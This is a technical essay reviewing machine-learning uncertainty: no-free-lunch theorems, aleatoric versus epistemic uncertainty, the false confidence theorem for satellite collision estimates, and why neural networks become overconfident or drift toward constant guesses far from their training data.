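The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible ways of labeling the inputs. With two labels, that error is one half. In the oatmeal example, four labelings remain possible for the two missing kinds of bowl. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it is right about both in one labeling, about one of them in two labelings, and about neither in one. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds does just as well on average.

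Some researchers concluded that all learning algorithms are equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because it relies on an average that treats all labelings as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Nobody has given a good reason to believe this assumption. If it were true, then even after a million different kinds of bowl had all been bland, the next kind would still have a 50% chance of being tasty.

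A weaker result, which does not need the assumption, is that every algorithm that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. An algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning a preference among functions that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, this preference comes from the network's design and training. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that one can justify a learning method relative to a chosen class of functions, but that no class has an absolute justification. Testing on held-out data does not avoid the problem. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a scientist who selects among algorithms this way is also a learning algorithm, so the theorems apply to the scientist too.

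In any prediction from data, the data alone give no reason to prefer one fitting function over another. If that were enough to make confidence unwarranted, no generalization would be warranted. An argument against confidence therefore needs the stronger premise that neither the data nor any assumption we have good reason to accept favours one answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think we should look for reasons to accept an assumption in the subject at hand, not in a general principle that nature is regular. For new digits by the same writers, the assumption is that they resemble the old ones, which a developer can check on a sample. No reasonable assumption makes it nearly certain that the Devanagari letter is a 3.

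### Three hard cases

A prediction can lie far outside the data and still have strong support. Six planets were known before 1781, the farthest of them, Saturn, about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth. According to Kepler's third law, a planet's period in years is its distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, raised to the power 1.5. Uranus, at 19.2 units, should take $19.2^{1.5} \approx 84$ years to orbit the Sun, which matches its actual period. A fifth-degree polynomial can fit the six earlier planets exactly, but it gives Uranus a period of minus several hundred years. Astronomers had good reasons to trust Kepler's law over the polynomial: it is simpler, the moons of Jupiter obey it too, and Newton had derived it from a general theory of motion.

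The opposite case occurs when someone asks a language model for a person's birthday that appears nowhere in its training data. The input is not unusual, because the question looks like thousands of others that the model can answer. But nothing in the data or in any sensible assumption favours one day much over another, so the warranted confidence in any date is about 1 in 365. If the model gives 12 March with 90% confidence, that confidence is unsupported even if the date happens to be correct. A theorem about why calibrated language models state falsehoods is also based on such arbitrary facts.

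The third case is a classifier that relies on background scenery. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. Classifying by the animal and classifying by the ground then fit the photographs equally well, but they give different answers for a cow on a beach. If the network has learned to classify by the ground, it may label the cow a camel with 99% confidence. This confidence is unsupported, because the developer knows that cows can walk on sand and has no reason to prefer the ground as a guide.

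Sometimes, however, the training data favour the wrong function. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Because the doctors may have known things that the image did not show, the ink was real evidence, and a network that did not use it would have been less accurate on the training data. In use, the network would be applied to skin that no doctor had yet marked, so its confidence rested on an assumption that its developers had reason to reject. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from underspecification, because every accurate network trained on these images would share it.

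### Calibrated but unsupported, and supported but wrong

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions about birthdays, each with 90% confidence. It correctly answers the 90 whose dates are in its training data, then guesses the other ten and gets them all wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated on the 100 questions, because 90% of its answers are right. But its confidence on the ten missing birthdays is about 300 times higher than the evidence warrants, and its confidence on the others is too low. Comparing its overall accuracy with its confidence would reveal neither problem.

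A prediction can be wrong even when the evidence justifies its confidence. Each holder of one of a million lottery tickets should be almost certain of losing, although one of them will win. Such errors can also be systematic. If a scanner that a hospital inspects every day develops a fault overnight, the classifier may be overconfident on all of that morning's scans, even though its confidence was reasonable given what the staff knew.

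### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster with records of thousands of similar days may be sure that the chance of rain is 50%. If she has hardly any data, she may estimate it at 20% and have little idea whether this is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses roughly this example to explain a standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. On the usual definition, more data could remove only epistemic uncertainty.

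Bayesian averaging is the standard way to take both into account. Instead of choosing one function, it combines the predictions of all of them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_f P(y \mid x, f)\,P(f \mid D), \qquad P(f \mid D) \propto P(D \mid f)\,P(f).$$

Here $D$ is the training data, and $P(f)$ is the prior, the probability assigned to function $f$ before seeing the data. $P(D \mid f)$ measures how well $f$ fits the data. A large network has too many possible parameter settings for anyone to compute this sum exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

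If several functions fit the data equally well, $P(D \mid f)$ is the same for all of them, so training leaves their relative weights unchanged. The average then weights their predictions according to the prior. With equal weights on the four labelings of the oatmeal, each missing kind of bowl has a 50% chance of being tasty. If the prior instead favours regularity, giving 70% of the weight to the labeling with no tasty bowls and 10% to each of the others, the same six observations lead to a 20% chance. Averaging therefore makes the assumptions explicit, but they still have to come from the prior.

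The average can also hide the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. If one function gives "cat" a probability of 1, another gives it 0, and they have equal weight, the average is 50%. If both functions give 50%, the average is 50% again. A common formula separates the two cases with entropy $H$, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\text{average prediction}\bigr]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\text{average of } H\bigl[\text{each prediction}\bigr]}_{\text{"aleatoric"}} = \text{"epistemic"}$$

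The total uncertainty is one bit whether the functions contradict each other or both give 50%, but it is all epistemic in the first case and all aleatoric in the second.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that dividing uncertainty into these two kinds has caused confusion because researchers use the two words for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinitely many examples. The formula for epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much uncertainty would fall with more data, and the estimate can be badly wrong when data are scarce. They also point out that an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs even if those beliefs match reality poorly.

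Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose a person loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being caught in the rain without it. The expected loss of the best action is 0.05 when the chance of rain is 50%, and it reaches its maximum of 0.09 when the chance is 10%. By this measure, the person is most uncertain at 10%. The measure still depends on the person's beliefs, and Bickford Smith and colleagues insist that only a comparison with external data can show whether to trust a model.

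Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data do not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose inputs come from two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where labels are coin flips. In the second region, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input from the second region, the Bayesian average is 50%, and by the entropy formula all of this uncertainty is epistemic. More examples from the first region never reduce it, but a single example from the second removes it.

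Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data one can collect. In the hospital's case, we may learn less about the new machine from another million scans from the old machines than from a few of its own. The prior can also matter a great deal. If someone had started out 95% sure that the hidden bit was 1, the average would have stayed at 95% no matter how much data they collected from the first region, even if the bit was 0.

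### Can one probability express ignorance?

Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, thinks that a probability of 50% cannot represent both a fair coin and complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity should answer "between 0 and 1" when asked for the probability that it lies in some range. The traditional alternative is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to assign unequal ones, but it can give contradictory results. Suppose we know only that a square's side is at most one metre. If we apply the principle to the side, the probability that it is under half a metre is 1/2. If we apply it to the area, the probability of the same event is 1/4, because a square with a side under half a metre has an area under a quarter of a square metre. Martin notes that statisticians still have no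 consensus on which default priors are right.

The problem has practical consequences for satellites. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine how operators compute the probability that two satellites will collide. Suppose the combined radius of the satellites is $R$, and the error in their estimated separation has a standard deviation of $S$ in each direction. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the computed probability of collision is only

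$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

When $S$ is ten times $R$, which is common, this is 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking data show and even if the satellites are about to collide. Worse data make the confidence even higher. A group at NASA treated approaches as high-risk when the computed probability exceeded 0.044%, but once $S$ is more than about 34 times $R$, no data can produce a probability that high.

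Balch and colleagues trace this to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. An operator with poor data has little reason to believe in a collision, but additivity turns this into strong belief in safety. Their false confidence theorem generalizes the point. Take any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, with a density that is almost never infinite. For any true value $\theta$ and any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ but satisfies

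$$P_\theta\bigl(\text{the method gives } A \text{ a probability of at least } 1-\alpha\bigr) \ge p.$$

To prove this, let $\eta$ be large enough that the density stays below it with probability at least $p$. Whenever the density does stay below $\eta$, a region of volume $\alpha/\eta$ around the true value gets a probability of at most $\alpha$. The false statement that the true value lies outside this region then gets a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

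Some cases covered by the false confidence theorem seem harmless. If a woman is exactly 170 cm tall, the statement that her height differs from 170 cm by more than a millionth of a centimetre is false, but anyone who had only seen her across a street would be right to bet on it. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such statements is no cause for alarm, but they find worse cases when the quantity of interest is a ratio. In one simulation, the true ratio was 10, and each of its two parts was measured 100 times, with noise. More than 80% of the time, the Bayesian calculation gave a probability of 5% or less to the range from 6 to 14, which contains the true ratio. The noise was very large compared with the two quantities, so the data gave little information about their ratio, and a Bayesian could fairly reply that most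 of the plausible values were outside that range.

In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024), Martin tries to identify which statements are at risk of false confidence. Roughly, a statement is safe if it places an unknown point on one side of a straight line, and at risk if it places the point outside a rounded region. The statement that two satellites will miss each other is at risk because it places one satellite outside a circle around the other. Martin acknowledges that statisticians have largely not taken the false confidence theorem very seriously.

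In one reply, *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) accept the problem but blame the Bayesian calculation. They build a distribution directly for the distance between the satellites, so that its intervals contain the true distance at the stated rate. In one of their examples, satellites with a combined radius of 2 will pass at a distance of 1.99, so they just collide, but a noisy measurement puts the distance at 5. The Bayesian calculation puts the probability of a collision at just under 5%, and their method puts it at 22%. When they simulated many such measurements, their method assigned over 95% confidence to safety only 5% of the time, whatever the noise. Balch, Martin and Ferson answered that the theorem applies to this method too. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) disagrees, because the method can place a lump of probability on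 a single distance, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

Martin's solution is to give up additivity, so that belief in a collision and belief in safety may add up to less than one, with the rest committed to neither. An operator with poor data can then report little belief in either. The operator must still decide whether to move the satellite, and for a forced decision the source of the uncertainty may not matter. Balch and colleagues suggest moving it whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two satellites overlap.

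Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different things. The theorem concerns how often noisy data would lead to strong belief in something false, given a fixed true situation. Calibration is measured across all the cases with 99.5% confidence, by counting how many turn out well. If one in 200 close approaches ends in a collision, an operator who always reports 99.5% confidence in safety is perfectly calibrated but never predicts a collision. That figure would have real support if it came from a record of past approaches, and *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023) accepts that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real. In the satellite calculation, however, the high confidence comes from a default prior and poor data.

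The theorem concerns unknown continuous quantities, so it does not apply directly to a classifier's probabilities for a list of classes. But additivity causes a similar difficulty. Even if a digit classifier spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, it still gives a Devanagari letter a 100% probability of being a digit.

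## How neural networks behave far from their data

A digit classifier shown a Devanagari letter could express its uncertainty by giving each digit a probability of 10%. Two well-known results seem to disagree about whether trained networks become uncertain in this way on unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes almost certain of a single class as its input moves away in almost any direction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which is 10% each for ten equally common classes.

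### Networks made of flat pieces

The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and passes the results through ReLUs.

The function $|x|$ is a network of this kind with two units, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. It has two straight pieces. Only the first unit is active when $x$ is positive, and only the second when $x$ is negative.

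Larger networks also consist of such pieces, only many more of them. As long as the same units stay active, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions, and in region $r$ its logits are

$$f(x) = V_r x + a_r,$$

where $V_r$ has one row of weights for each class and $a_r$ has one constant for each class. The number of regions is finite. Each one has flat sides and is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling have the same structure. Since finitely many regions have to fill an infinite space, some of them must extend to infinity.

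### Why confidence tends to 1

The simplest example has one input $x$ and two classes. Suppose that for every positive $x$ the logit of class A is $2x$ and the logit of class B is 0. The confidence in A is then $e^{2x}/(e^{2x}+1)$, which is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.99995 at $x = 5$, even if all the training inputs were between −1 and 1.

The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and classes. Suppose that in every region, no two classes have identical rows of weights. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

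$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1.$$

Here $\alpha x$ is the input $x$ with every entry multiplied by $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves along the ray from the origin through $x$. The proof follows.

1. The ray eventually stays in one region. If it left a region and came back, the region would contain two points of the ray but not everything between them, which is impossible for a convex region. So the ray visits each region at most once, and there are only finitely many.
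2. In the last region, the logit of class $j$ at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha s_j + a_j$, where $s_j$ is the sum of the numbers in $x$ weighted by the row for class $j$. As a function of $\alpha$, this is a straight line with slope $s_j$.
3. For almost every $x$, one class $k$ has a steeper slope than all the others. Two classes with different weights have equal slopes only if $x$ lies on a certain flat surface, and finitely many flat surfaces take up no volume.
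4. The confidence in class $k$ is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (s_k - s_j) - (a_k - a_j)}}.$$

Since $s_k - s_j$ is positive for every other class $j$, each term of the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence tends to 1.

Hein and colleagues call the condition on the weights very weak and find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it in every outer region. But the condition can fail in a single direction. If all the units output zero along a ray, the logits stop changing, and so does the confidence. One of 15 small networks that Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained for *Exactness at Inference* flattened out on one side in roughly this way, though these networks had only one input and used a smoother activation function than the ReLU.

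The high confidence described by the theorem can be correct. If $x$ is the number of kilograms by which a parcel exceeds a weight limit, and class A is "too heavy", near-certainty at $x = 5$ is right. The problem is that confidence rises in the same way along almost every ray, whether or not there is reason to expect the trend to continue.

### Temperature scaling and radial-basis networks

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the logits by $T$ makes all the slopes $T$ times smaller but does not change which one is steepest. With $T = 10$, the confidence in the two-class example falls to 0.73 at $x = 5$ but is still 0.99995 at $x = 50$. At $x = 1$, where there is training data, it falls from 0.88 to 0.55. Rejecting inputs with low confidence does not help either, because the most distant inputs have the highest confidence.

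Radial-basis networks, an older design, behave differently. Their logits are

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2},$$

where $x_l$ is the $l$-th training input, $w_{kl}$ is a weight that training adjusts, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the influence of a training input fades with distance. With $\gamma = 1$, a training input contributes 37% of its weight at a distance of 1, and about 0.01% at a distance of 3. Far from all the training inputs, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

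Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With $K$ classes, every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}.$$

For ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability is between 9% and 11% at distances beyond about 2.6. Hein and colleagues wrote that finding a similar guarantee for standard neural networks is a very important open problem.

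Equal probabilities are not always warranted, though. If 1% of patients have a disease, a radial-basis network will still put the chance near 50% for a patient unlike any in its data. Distance from the data can also be a poor guide to how much evidence there is, as Kepler's law and Uranus showed. In an example from Rocha and colleagues, a wave pattern follows an exact formula. For a model that had recovered the formula, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Distance-based methods rated these queries the most uncertain, and ensembles of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to them.

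### Confidence of ordinary image classifiers

Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks on four image collections and measured their average confidence on other images. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of real images or choosing values at random, then blurred them and stretched the contrast to the full range.

| Training images | Confidence on own test set | Confidence on other images | Confidence on noise | Chance | Factor for 99.9% |
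|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.821 (letters) | 0.463 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 | 0.1 | 28.1 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 0.800 (house numbers) | 0.825 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.570 (house numbers) | 0.614 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test photographs and classified 91.1% of them correctly. Its average confidence was 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on noise. Its ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so every answer on house numbers and noise was wrong. Some of the digit network's confidence on letters may be reasonable, because a handwritten O looks much like a 0, but such a resemblance can't explain the results for noise.

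These networks are from 2018, and Hein and colleagues did not recalibrate them. But the CIFAR-10 network was only about 4 percentage points overconfident on its own test photographs, so recalibrating it by fitting a temperature to such photographs would probably not have changed the figures much. All the networks were also trained with a penalty on large parameters, which tends to reduce overconfidence.

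To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They always found a large enough factor, and the last column of the table gives its median over 10,000 trials. Even networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise eventually reached 99.9%.

Most of the multiplied images are invalid because their pixel values exceed the maximum. But when Hein and colleagues lowered those values to the maximum, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a random image end up at the maximum, much as in an overexposed photograph.

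In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues tested networks on noise images multiplied by 10,000. For each ordinary network, they set a confidence threshold that 95% of its familiar test images passed. On average, at least 99.4% of the noise images also passed.

### One feature is enough, and several networks may not help

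The numbers in an input rarely all grow by the same factor. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved that a similar result holds when only one number grows, if every logit depends on that number in the last region and no two logits change with it at the same rate.

Such changes can happen by accident in medical records. If a laboratory reports creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, the recorded number is about 88 times larger. Forecasting also routinely takes time, as an input feature, beyond its training range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem of Hein and colleagues to a system that predicts the course of the disease from a patient's earlier data. The system's predictions already showed their limiting behaviour a few years after the last observation, so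 inputs need not be very far from the data for this behaviour to appear.

Ulmer and Cinà also studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and dropout, which randomly switches off units in one network to get varied predictions. They proved that four common measures of uncertainty, including the entropy formula from the previous section, approach fixed values as the feature grows.

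Suppose an ensemble has five networks and, far along some ray, three are certain of class A and two are certain of class B. The average probability of A stays at 60% however much farther the input moves. The total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, all of it epistemic by the formula. If all five networks were certain of A, the uncertainty would be zero. The uncertainty doesn't grow with distance in either case, so a user can't infer from it how far the input is from the training data.

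Far from the training data, uncertainty does not necessarily become constant in directions that run along the boundary between two classes. On one synthetic dataset, about 6% of the points Ulmer and Cinà plotted violated a condition of their theorem. An ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ also had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty. The Laplace method, which averages over a continuous distribution of parameter settings rather than a few networks, can keep the average confidence below 1.

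### The drift towards the best constant guess

Kang and colleagues started from a different question. Suppose a network had to give the same output $c$ for every input. The output with the lowest training loss would be

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i),$$

where $y_i$ are the training labels and $L$ is the loss. They call this the optimal constant solution. For log loss, it gives each class its share of the training labels. For squared error, it is the average label.

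They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data. For example, networks trained on ordinary photographs were tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and a network trained on skin images from one country was tested on images from another. Most of the networks were convolutional, but the one for product reviews was DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models).

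To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, Kang and colleagues trained a second, simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score is the average probability it gives to the right answer on the test data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them, and a score of 1 means it always can. They acknowledge that the score can be high even when nothing in the test set is new. For example, the classifier could easily recognize a test set that contained only photographs of one breed of dog, even if that breed was also in the training set.

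They measured how far the predictions were from the best constant guess with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k} p_k(x_i) \log \frac{p_k(x_i)}{c^*_k}.$$

Here $c^*_k$ is the share of class $k$ among the training labels, and the $x_i$ are the test inputs. With ten equally common classes, $D$ is zero if the network always gives each class a probability of 10%, 0.51 if it always gives one class 50% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, and 2.30 if it is always certain.

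Across these datasets, the predictions moved closer to the best constant guess as the strangeness score rose. Networks that predicted a number and a margin of error did the same. Their margins widened as the inputs became stranger, so the drift isn't just every output shrinking towards zero.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the difference between old and new reviews larger. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the best constant guess.

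### Why the drift happens

Each layer of a trained network responds strongly to some patterns in the previous layer's outputs and weakly to others. In a toy example, a unit adds two features. A familiar input with features $(3, 3)$ gives 6, while an unfamiliar input with features $(3, -3)$ gives 0, although its features are just as large. If this happens in layer after layer, little of the input reaches the output, which then depends mostly on the biases.

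Kang and colleagues studied networks trained on digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the features lined up less well with the weights, and the signals in the later layers shrank. They also calculated that if the signal in a late layer were zero, so that only the biases mattered, the networks' output would be close to the best constant guess. They saw the signals shrink in the same way in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs.

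*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained without labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly smaller final features for new CIFAR-10 photographs than for their training photographs, and much smaller ones for photographs from CIFAR-100. The same pattern appeared when networks were trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

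Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified case with two classes and deep ReLU networks with no biases except possibly a final one. Earlier mathematical work had shown that training pushes such networks towards weights that respond to little more than one direction in each layer. Kang and colleagues proved that if the features of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component in that direction in even one layer, the final output must be small. They hypothesised, but did not prove, that unfamiliar inputs have such features.

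In the simplified case, the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. This bias approximates the best constant guess if those examples have a similar mix of classes to the whole training set.

The drift toward the best constant guess has clear exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the network. When Kang and colleagues altered digits this way, the predictions moved further from that guess while the features grew larger. Presumably the alterations bring the features more in line with the weights.

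Another exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its estimates drifted as expected when the faces were blurred, but when specks of noise were added, the estimated age rose with the number of specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, it treated noise that a person would find strange as strong evidence of old age.

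### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues made changes that mostly kept inputs within the normal range. If an image's brightest pixel is already at the maximum, multiplying the image by anything above 1 makes it invalid. A sketch of a dog, by contrast, has ordinary pixel values in an unusual arrangement.

The simplified networks of Kang and colleagues can be either unsure or almost certain about an unfamiliar input, depending on its scale. These networks have no biases, so doubling every number in the input doubles the output of every layer. Suppose an unfamiliar input produces a gap of only 0.01 between the two logits, which gives a confidence of about 50%. Multiplying that input by 1,000 widens the gap to 10 and raises the confidence to 99.995%. The theory limits the size of the inputs, so it does not cover the second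 case.

The number of input features may matter too. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied idealized networks with infinitely many units per layer. The average prediction of these networks is a weighted combination of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. Their calculations suggest that with very many features, these similarities are nearly the same for all inputs of moderate size. The prediction is then nearly constant, in line with the drift, and may start to grow only for much larger inputs.

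Rocha and colleagues also think that both results are correct, but their explanation is partly mistaken. They argue that runaway growth occurs only in networks that predict unrestricted numbers, because softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit. But the logits behind those probabilities can. As the gap between the largest logit and the others grows, the probabilities converge to certainty about one class, not to the class frequencies. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about this case.

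The two sets of measurements also agree better than the papers' titles suggest. As Kang and colleagues would predict, the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was less confident on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs. A randomly chosen photograph had higher confidence than a randomly chosen house number 85% of the time. But average confidence fell only from 94.9% to 80.0%, still far above 10%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

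Even if a network's predictions drifted all the way to the best constant guess, its confidence would not always be warranted. If 90% of a hospital's training scans show healthy patients, the best constant guess for any scan is "healthy" with 90% confidence. That confidence is reasonable for a strange scan of a patient from the same population, but much less so if the scan looks strange because the patient has a rare disease.

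### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most transformers contain layer normalization, which subtracts the average from a layer's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. The lists $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(1000, 2000, 3000)$ both become $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. Rashid and colleagues point out that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit, which cannot happen after layer normalization. It can still happen with batch normalization, which is common in image networks, because after training it rescales by fixed amounts calculated from the training data, so a larger input still produces larger outputs.

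A network with bounded logits can still be highly confident. If the largest possible gap between two logits is 10, its confidence can reach 99.995%.

Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for their idealized networks when the networks predict numbers. One layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction within a limit that depends on the training data, but without any, the average prediction grows without limit for some training sets. They then trained real networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface than any in training. Networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for those without it, although both did about equally well on smaller proteins. Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that a limited prediction is always better, since some trends do continue.

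The smoother units in many transformers offer no such protection by themselves. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the popular GELU unit. Rocha and colleagues trained small GELU networks without normalization to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. At 200 and −200, where the right answer is 40,000, one network predicted about 1,100 and 1,180. Its output grew nearly linearly far from the data, as a ReLU network's would, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks kept growing in both directions.

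Moving an input along a ray hardly makes sense for language models, because a word can't be multiplied by 1,000. Ulmer and Cinà note that their reasoning does not apply to inputs limited to a fixed set of values. A strange text is an unusual combination of familiar words, so it resembles a sketch of a dog more than an image with its pixel values multiplied. Language models can also give default answers to unfamiliar questions, but those defaults depend on the fine-tuning examples.

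Tests of transformers that predict numbers have found a third kind of behaviour, in which predictions level off instead of growing without limit or returning to the average. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) examined transformers that see examples of a function in their input and have to predict its value at a new point. The transformers followed the function well within the training range, but beyond it their predictions levelled off at a fixed upper or lower limit, regardless of the function or the examples.

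TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, has a similar limitation. In one test in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), it was given examples with inputs between 1 and 2, then predicted outputs for inputs between 2 and 10. Its predictions stayed within the range of the example outputs, and its error was 80.3%. Taking logarithms suited the relation and lowered linear regression's error, but TabPFN's error was still 85.4%.

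When the relation was a repeating wave, however, TabPFN succeeded on distant inputs once the experimenters represented each input as a position on a circle. Distant inputs then had the same positions as training inputs. An input's distance from the training data therefore depends on its representation.

TabPFN's margins of error were better than these predictions might suggest. *TabPFN* (2025), a separate evaluation of the model, compared its 95% prediction intervals with those of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method. Within the training range, TabPFN's intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Outside it, they did so substantially more often than the Gaussian process intervals, which contained the true value less than 72% of the time for a straight line and less than 9% for a quadratic curve.

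## Measured accuracy and confidence when the inputs change

Suppose an image classifier is right on 95% of familiar photographs, with an average confidence of 96%. On blurred photographs, it is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. Blur makes the classifier less confident but more overconfident, because its confidence falls by 16 percentage points while its accuracy falls by 35. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 1 point to 20.

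This classifier's confidence drops on blurred photographs, so a low value is a useful warning, but blur also makes the confidence less trustworthy. These two findings could seem contradictory if they were published separately, though both would be correct. Similarly, the drift towards the best constant guess described in the previous section can occur alongside growing overconfidence, provided that accuracy falls faster than confidence.

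### Confidence as a warning sign

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that mean nothing to a person but that a network classifies with near-certainty. Their algorithm started from random images, altered them at random, and kept an altered image whenever the network gave it higher confidence for some class than any earlier image had received. For a digit-recognition network with an error rate under 1%, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that look like television static but that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

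AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 22%, although confidence reached at least 99% for an image in 45 classes. When the algorithm instead built its images from repeated and symmetrical shapes, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs. Many of these patterns contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball.

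Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. The ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. The digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining as before.

A search produced these images, so they show that a model can be confident about meaningless images, but not how often a user would encounter one. Calibration can't be measured on such images because they have no natural population. The confidence is still unjustified, since photographs of baseballs give no grounds for near-certainty that some red stitching on its own is a baseball.

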